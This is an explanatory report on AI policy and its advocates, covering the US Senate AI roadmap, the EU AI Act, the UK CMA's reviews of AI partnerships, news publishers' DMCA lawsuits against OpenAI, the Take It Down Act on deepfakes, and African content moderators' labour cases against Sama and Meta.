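Heinrich had spent longer on AI than most of his colleagues in the US Senate. He told Chow that after ChatGPT appeared, other senators began asking him what the AI Caucus was and what they needed to know. He thought it would be unwise for lawmakers to put off setting any guardrails, as they had in the early years of the internet and social media. He also wanted the American AI industry to keep growing and hoped for advances in science and medicine.

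In May 2024 Heinrich and three other senators, including the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, published a roadmap for AI policy. They called for at least $32 billion a year for AI research outside defence. On risks, they mostly listed questions for Senate committees to look into, and critics complained that this put off the hard choices. The roadmap had no legal force, so it could affect policy only through later bills.

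Heinrich's bills dealt with narrower problems than SB 1047. One would have given more researchers access to the computing and data needed for AI. Another was meant to stop AI developers from using journalists' work without consent, and a third called for measuring AI's effects on the environment. None had become law when that Congress ended in January 2025. Heinrich had warned about waiting too long, and two years later the federal rules for frontier models were still drafts.

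### Thierry Breton and the EU AI Act

Breton could point to a finished law, the EU's AI Act. The last round of talks on it, between the European Parliament, the member states and the European Commission, took 38 hours. Breton told Serhan that he had acted as an "honest broker". Before he joined the Commission, he had been a computer scientist, a novelist, a telecoms executive and France's finance minister.

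General-purpose models were among the hardest subjects. France, Germany and Italy had wanted codes of conduct for these models instead of binding rules, partly to protect European developers. The final Act has two tiers of binding rules. Every developer of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, give information to businesses that build on the model, have a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of models that pose a "systemic risk" must also test them, reduce the risks, protect the models against theft, and report serious incidents to the Commission. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses such a risk. This threshold is a tenth of California's, so the European rules can cover more models.

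Breton resigned on 16 September 2024, 11 days after the list appeared, and accused the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, of pressing France to nominate someone else. In December 2025 the US State Department barred him and four campaigners against online hate and disinformation from entering the country, saying they had pushed American platforms to censor Americans. The ban concerned his work on the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, and had little to do with the AI Act.

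The AI Act's bans on certain uses of AI, such as social scoring, have applied since February 2025. The duties for new general-purpose models followed in August 2025, and developers of older models have until August 2027 to comply. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For the largest companies, this maximum is thousands of times the maximum fine under SB 53.

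The rules for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, were due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them until December 2027, and until August 2028 for AI built into products that other safety laws cover. It argued that the technical standards companies needed were not ready.

### Sarah Cardell and the partnerships

Cardell worried more about who would control AI models than about what the models might do. In April 2024 the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) found more than 90 partnerships and investments that linked the same few firms, including Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia. According to Fortune (2024), she said the authority had begun its review out of curiosity but now had "real concerns".

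She was worried because these firms supplied the computing power, data and skilled staff that developers need and also controlled the apps and platforms through which people reach AI, according to Computing's *CMA raises red flag over competition concerns in AI foundation models*. Such a firm can favour its own models or those of its partners, and customers could then face higher prices, poorer quality and less choice. On the other hand, training a frontier model is so expensive that a young company may be able to compete only with a large partner's money and computers. Anthropic had taken money from both Amazon and Google.

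The CMA can investigate a deal under its merger powers only if two conditions hold. One firm must gain at least "material influence" over the other's policy, which can happen without a majority of the shares. The deal must also be large enough, judged by the target's turnover in Britain or by the two firms' combined share of a market there. The partnerships that the CMA examined under this test fell outside its powers:

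| Partnership | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon and Anthropic | September 2024 | Anthropic's British turnover and the firms' combined market share were too small |
| Google and Anthropic | November 2024 | Google had not gained material influence over Anthropic |
| Microsoft and OpenAI | March 2025 | Microsoft had had material influence since 2019 but had not gone on to gain control |

None of these decisions found that a partnership was good for competition. In the Microsoft case, the CMA warned against reading its decision as a clean bill of health. The test suits ordinary takeovers better than AI partnerships, in which a cloud supplier can become important to a developer without buying control of it, and while the developer still sells little in Britain.

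Political priorities had also shifted toward economic growth. At a Financial Times summit in November 2024, Cardell presented competition as part of the government's growth plan (Cardell, 2024, *Supporting growth and unlocking the opportunities of AI*). Two months later the government, which wanted regulators to do more for growth, replaced the CMA's chair with Doug Gurr, a former head of Amazon's British business.

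The CMA's new powers over large technology firms, which TIME mentioned in Cardell's profile, took effect in January 2025 and do not depend on a merger. In October 2025 the authority used them to designate Google as having "strategic market status" in search, including the AI summaries that appear above search results, so that it could set rules for how Google treats other businesses. In January 2026 it proposed that Google let publishers keep their work out of those summaries without disappearing from ordinary search results.

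## A litigator and three advocates: Matt Topic, Francesca Mani, Mophat Okinyi and Kauna Malgwi

In February 2024 the Chicago law firm Loevy & Loevy sued OpenAI on behalf of three online news outlets. TIME named one of the firm's lawyers, Matt Topic, among the Shapers on its 2024 list, along with Francesca Mani, a schoolgirl who campaigned against sexual deepfakes, and Mophat Okinyi and Kauna Malgwi, former content moderators who were organising workers in Africa.

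### Matt Topic and the missing bylines

Topic had worked on police brutality cases and helped inventors protect their patents. His clients against OpenAI were The Intercept, Raw Story and AlterNet. Bloomberg's *AI Firms Face Growing List of Lawsuits. Here's What to Watch* (2024) describes two lawsuits, one for The Intercept and one for the other two. Topic was part of a team, and a motion that Raw Story (2025) filed lists seven of the firm's lawyers. In TIME's *Matt Topic* (2024), he calls the displacement of human journalism by "AI garbage" an existential threat to the news business.

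#### Why the firm avoided an infringement claim

An American publisher has to register a work with the US Copyright Office before it can sue for infringement. To claim statutory damages, which don't require proof of financial loss, it must usually have registered the work before the infringement began. A print newspaper can register its issues for a single monthly fee, and TIME notes that the New York Times relied on such registrations in its suit against OpenAI. Online publishers, however, had to pay to register each article.

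Raw Story (2026) publishes between 40 and 60 original articles a day. At the standard copyright registration fee of $65 each, registering them all would cost between about $950,000 and $1.4 million a year. Raw Story and AlterNet had together published more than 400,000 pieces, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Raw Story Media, Inc. v. OpenAI, Inc* (2024), so registering the archive would have cost about $26 million. In August 2024, the Copyright Office began letting online publishers register articles in bulk, but a publisher that registers an old article may not get all the benefits retroactively.

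Loevy & Loevy used the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) of 1998 instead. Section 1202 of the act protects copyright management information (CMI), the identifying details attached to a work, such as its title, author, owner and terms of use. A publisher does not need to register an article to bring a claim under this section, so if Topic's side won, the precedent could protect every online publisher and its archive.

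#### The claim applied to one article

A Raw Story article might include a headline, a reporter's name, a copyright notice and a link to the site's terms of use. The publishers say OpenAI downloaded pages like this, used software to keep only the body of each article, and trained the models behind ChatGPT on that text. OpenAI wrote in 2019 that it had used two such programs, Dragnet and Newspaper, to extract text from web pages for GPT-2, an early model.

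To win damages, the publisher has to prove that:

- the article carried CMI, and OpenAI removed it without permission
- OpenAI removed it intentionally, and not by accident
- OpenAI knew, or had reasonable grounds to know, that the removal would induce, enable, facilitate or conceal copyright infringement

Skadden's *Digital Millennium Copyright Act Claims in AI Training Cases* (2024) treats both intent and knowledge as part of the claim. Intent to remove may be fairly easy to show if OpenAI chose the software because it discards everything but the main text. Knowledge is harder to show, since a developer can say that it discarded menus, notices and bylines because they were useless for training, with no thought of hiding anything. The publisher can answer that a chatbot trained on text without bylines will repeat journalists' work without naming them, so readers cannot tell that it is copied.

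The publishers also had little direct evidence, because OpenAI had not published its training sets. Patently-O's *Raw Story v. OpenAI* (2024) explains that they relied on approximations of those sets and argued that ChatGPT would have included authors and titles in its answers if it had learned from articles that still had them. This inference is weak, because a model can learn from an article with a byline and still leave the byline out of its answers. The extraction software is therefore better evidence than ChatGPT's answers.

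A publisher that wins can choose between its actual damages and statutory damages of $2,500 to $25,000 for each violation. Raw Story would struggle to show that one missing byline had cost it anything, so statutory damages matter most. If each article counts as one violation, statutory damages for 1,000 articles would be $2.5 million to $25 million, and the publishers say OpenAI used thousands.

#### Why two similar cases fared differently

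A person who sues in a US federal court must have standing, which requires a concrete injury and not just proof that the defendant broke a law. The Supreme Court ruled in *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021) that the injury must closely resemble a harm that American courts have traditionally accepted as grounds for a lawsuit. The two cases went to different judges in the same Manhattan court, and the judges disagreed about whether removing a byline is such a harm.

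Judge Colleen McMahon dismissed Raw Story and AlterNet's case on 7 November 2024. She held that removing CMI to train an AI model is not a concrete injury unless someone also disseminates the work without it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats Raw Story Copyright, Training Lawsuit, for Now* (2024). She thought ChatGPT was unlikely to reproduce one of the publishers' articles because it had learned from so much other text. In her view, the publishers' real complaint was that OpenAI had used their work without paying.

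Judge Jed Rakoff let The Intercept's main claim proceed later that month and gave his reasons in February 2025. He wrote that the DMCA "adds another stick to the bundle of property rights" an author already has, as quoted in eWeek's *OpenAI Must Face Copyright Lawsuit, Judge Cites “Property-Based Harms”*. Courts have long let owners sue over interference with their property without proving further loss. Rakoff also thought protecting CMI gives people the same incentives to create as traditional copyright, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Intercept Media, Inc. v. OpenAI, Inc* (2025). He did not mention McMahon's opinion, an omission that Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Rakoff's long-awaited decision allowing DMCA 1202(b)(1) claim to proceed* (2025) calls curious.

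| | Raw Story and AlterNet | The Intercept |
|---|---|---|
| Judge | Colleen McMahon | Jed Rakoff |
| Is removing CMI an injury? | Not without dissemination | Yes, it resembles harm to property |
| Claims that went forward | None | The claim that OpenAI removed CMI |
| Claims dismissed | All | The claim that OpenAI distributed articles without CMI, and all claims against Microsoft |
| Position in December 2026 | An appeals court has revived the case | Waiting for a ruling on requests to decide issues without a trial |

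The facts do not explain the difference. The Intercept had expanded its complaint in June 2024, before Rakoff ruled, and Raw Story and AlterNet later proposed a nearly identical one. Bloomberg Law's *Raw Story Denied Opportunity to Amend OpenAI Copyright Suit* (2025) reported that McMahon rejected it in April 2025 because the new details about OpenAI's training sets did not change the kind of harm alleged. Judge Sidney Stein, who had taken over a group of copyright cases against OpenAI, refused in June 2025 to reconsider McMahon's decision. But in December, Stein's *Opinion & Order* (2025) let similar claims by another publisher, Ziff Davis, go ahead.

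#### OpenAI's defence and the appeal

Raw Story and AlterNet appealed. OpenAI's *Brief of Defendants-Appellees* (2025) argues that merely separating an article's title from its text injures nobody. Copyright owners can sue over infringement without showing further harm because a copyright is property. OpenAI says Section 1202 creates no property right and lets "any person" injured by the removal of CMI sue, including people who own no copyright. OpenAI also argues that the removal could not have caused the copying the publishers complain of, because by their own account it copied the articles first and removed the CMI afterwards.

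The publishers also compared their case to unjust enrichment, an old legal claim against someone who gains unfairly at another's expense. OpenAI replied that the publishers had not alleged any loss of their own.

The Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit heard the case in March 2026. Whitford (2026), in *US appeals court considers link between stripping, copying in AI training*, reported that the judges seemed to favour a narrower theory of harm over deciding whether removing CMI is an injury by itself. Their ruling on 4 December 2026 took the narrower approach. The court voted two to one to set aside the dismissal and told the lower court to let the publishers amend their complaint.

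Judge Richard Wesley wrote for the majority that the publishers had plausibly alleged that removing CMI itself made unauthorised copies of their articles (Faisal, 2026, *US Appeals Court Revives Raw Story's Copyright Case Against OpenAI*). This answers OpenAI's point about timing, because the extraction software removes the CMI and makes a new copy in one operation. Judge Dennis Jacobs dissented, arguing that the publishers would have suffered the same harm if the CMI had stayed attached. He has a point, since a model can learn just as much from an article with its byline as from one without.

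The court left the broader question of whether removing CMI is an injury in itself "for another day". The ruling is a narrower victory than Raw Story's publisher, Wendy Greenlaw, suggested when she called it a victory for the whole news industry. It settles only that the publishers can sue, and it makes their standing depend on copying, the kind of harm for which the firm had not sued.

Whether the copying was lawful also affects the rest of the claim. US law allows some unauthorised copying as fair use, and OpenAI says training is fair use. If the courts agree, the publishers will find it much harder to show that OpenAI knew it was helping or hiding an infringement.

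Stein may rule on fair use before Raw Story's case gets much further. On 4 September 2026, OpenAI, Microsoft and five news organisations, including The Intercept, asked him for summary judgment, a ruling on issues that do not need a trial. PPC Land's *OpenAI and Microsoft ask judge to end 10.8 million article copyright case* points out that the two sides' evidence barely overlaps. The publishers counted 10.8 million articles that OpenAI had taken, while OpenAI's expert found 24 word-for-word reproductions in 20 million chats.

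That is about one chat in 830,000, which supports McMahon's view that reproduction is unlikely in any one chat. But OpenAI's appeal brief cites a report that ChatGPT users sent more than 2.5 billion prompts a day in July 2025. If a typical chat had ten prompts, the same rate would still produce about 300 reproductions a day.

The publishers deny that training on their articles is fair use or that they gave OpenAI an implied licence, according to PayAuthors' *News publishers ask the court to deny OpenAI and Microsoft summary judgment* (2026). In early November they were still waiting for a ruling, and OpenAI was citing 20 outside briefs in its favour, including one from the US government (Rijo, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*, 2026).

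### Francesca Mani and deepfake laws

In October 2023 Mani learned that boys in her class at a New Jersey high school had used AI to make sexually explicit images of her and other girls. She said she and her classmates had "zero protection whatsoever". After she spoke out, girls from several countries wrote to her about similar experiences. TIME's *Francesca Mani* (2024) describes how Mani and her mother, Dorota, travelled around the United States asking for AI policies in schools, laws against such images and more respect for consent.

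Mani put schools first because she thought most of the abuse happened there. She worked on a national campaign for school district policies with Encode Justice, a youth group that also sponsored Wiener's SB 1047. A school can act faster than a legislature and can discipline a pupil without a criminal trial, but its rules do not apply to the company that made the software.

#### The Take It Down Act

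Mani also spoke at a hearing in support of Senator Ted Cruz's Take It Down bill. Congress passed it almost unanimously, and President Trump signed it in May 2025. The Act makes it a federal crime to knowingly publish intimate images of an identifiable person without consent, including realistic images made with AI. The maximum sentence is two years in prison, or three if the victim is a child. Threatening to publish such images is also a crime.

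Since 19 May 2026, websites and apps that host users' posts have had to give victims a way to request an image's removal. Within 48 hours of a valid request, they must take the image down and make reasonable efforts to remove identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission can seek fines of more than $50,000 per violation from companies that do not comply.

The Act puts little pressure on the companies whose software makes the images. It punishes publication, so a boy who makes a fake image and keeps it to himself does not break this law, and neither does the developer of the app he used. The distinction between making and publishing became important in January 2026, when people used xAI's chatbot, Grok, to make sexualised images of real women and children and posted them on X. X would soon have to remove such images on request, but the Act did not require xAI to stop Grok from making them.

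Free-speech groups objected mainly to the rules on removal. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, which campaigns for digital rights, warned that people could use the rules to remove lawful posts, including journalism and satire. A platform risks a fine if it leaves an image up and is protected from liability if it takes one down in good faith, so it has a strong incentive to remove doubtful images without looking closely. The Take It Down Act lacks two safeguards found in the DMCA's rules for removing pirated material, which let a person contest a removal and sue over a knowingly false request.

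The Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, which helps victims of this kind of abuse, supported a criminal ban but shared the concern about removals. It also feared that the government would enforce the Act selectively. Trump gave grounds for that fear in March 2025, when he told Congress that he would use the law for himself, saying nobody was treated worse online. But a slower procedure could also harm victims, since thousands of people can download an image while a platform considers an appeal. Congress could have kept the 48-hour deadline and added a penalty for false requests.

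#### How much was her doing

Mani's influence is easiest to trace in New Jersey. In April 2025 the state made it a crime, punishable by up to five years in prison, to create or share deceptive AI-generated media for unlawful purposes, and gave victims a right to sue. Governor Phil Murphy credited her campaign when he signed the bill. Unlike the federal Act, the state law covers making an image as well as publishing it.

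Her part in the federal Act is harder to separate from other people's, because she was one of several witnesses. Cruz had taken up the issue after hearing from the family of Elliston Berry, a Texas girl whose classmate had made similar images of her. Melania Trump later promoted the bill. Some state laws also predate Mani's campaign. Virginia banned sexual deepfakes in 2019, when the technology was much harder to use.

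### Mophat Okinyi, Kauna Malgwi and the moderators

Okinyi worked in Kenya for Sama, an outsourcing company, where he read and labelled thousands of descriptions of rape, child sexual abuse and other toxic material. OpenAI needed the labelled text for a system that helps make ChatGPT safer by detecting things it should not say. Okinyi says the work was gruelling and badly paid, that he developed mental health problems and that his wife left him. TIME reported in January 2023 that Sama's labellers on the project took home less than $2 an hour, while OpenAI's contracts set a rate of $12.50 an hour.

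OpenAI said it had not known about the conditions at Sama and no longer worked with the company. Sama said nobody had told it about mental health problems or family breakdowns at the time, and that workers could always see a counsellor. TIME's *Mophat Okinyi* (2024) includes both replies and discloses that Sama's investors include Salesforce, whose chief executive owns the magazine.

Both companies' answers rely on the division of responsibility that outsourcing creates. OpenAI could decide what it needed labelled and leave Sama to decide how workers did it. A worker who wanted better pay had to ask Sama, which depended on its contract with OpenAI.

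#### The union

Okinyi helped found the Content Moderators Union, which TIME calls the first union for AI data workers in Africa. By September 2024 he was its chair. It then had more than 400 members at several companies but was still waiting for official registration in Kenya. Data labellers worldwide probably number in the millions. He also used his savings to set up Techworker Community Africa, a charity that teaches workers their rights, helps them avoid insecure short-term contracts, and campaigns for better wages and mental health care. He thinks the biggest problem is that workers do not know their rights.

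Malgwi leads the union's Nigerian chapter. She fled the terrorist group Boko Haram in northern Nigeria in 2012, finished her education in Kenya and joined Sama in 2019. She says she thought she was taking a call centre job. Her work was to watch videos of atrocities, rapes and suicides and remove them from Facebook. Her decisions also helped Meta, Facebook's owner, train AI to detect similar videos. Sama denies misleading her and says all its staff understood the work before they started.

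#### The case against Meta

Sama stopped moderating for Facebook in 2023, after a worker publicly criticised its low pay and accused it of obstructing a union. Malgwi and about 260 others lost their jobs. Sama called this a business decision that had nothing to do with the whistleblower. Many of the moderators sued both companies over the redundancies.

Meta argued that Kenyan courts had no authority over it and that it did not employ the moderators. A Kenyan court disagreed in June 2023, ruling that Meta was their primary employer and ordering it to provide mental health care. Meta appealed and, according to TIME's *Kauna Malgwi* (2024), had not paid the redundancy money the moderators believed it owed them.

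Two weeks after TIME published its list, Kenya's Court of Appeal confirmed that the moderators could sue Meta in Kenya. The ruling was important for outsourced workers because a client that counts as an employer cannot leave all responsibility to its contractor. The court did not decide whether Meta owed the moderators anything. In December 2024 their lawyers filed medical reports by a Kenyan psychiatrist who had diagnosed post-traumatic stress disorder in more than 140 moderators. Meta said it required its contractors to provide counselling and pay above the local industry standard.

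The Kenyan government was less sympathetic to the moderators than the courts had been. President William Ruto wanted more outsourcing jobs for young Kenyans, and his allies backed a bill to protect foreign clients from lawsuits by their contractors' workers. Kenya faces a real difficulty because technology companies can move the work to another country if lawsuits make it expensive.

#### Beyond Kenya

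In February 2024 Malgwi told members of the European Parliament about her insomnia and her fear when she saw men with small children. She also said she was proud of reporting terrorist material, which had probably saved lives. Two months later the Parliament approved the Platform Work Directive, which makes it easier for people who work through apps and online platforms to claim the rights of employees. EU countries had until 2 December 2026 to put it into national law.

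TIME credits Malgwi with helping to influence laws outside Africa, but the European Commission had proposed the directive in 2021, and by the time she spoke, most of the negotiating was over. She acknowledged that the directive does nothing for moderators in Kenya or Nigeria, but hoped it would pressure companies to change their practices elsewhere.

Malgwi wanted moderators across Africa to organise because Meta was already looking for contractors outside Kenya. By April 2025 lawyers were preparing a case on behalf of moderators in Ghana, who were doing similar work for Meta through another contractor and described similar harm to their mental health.
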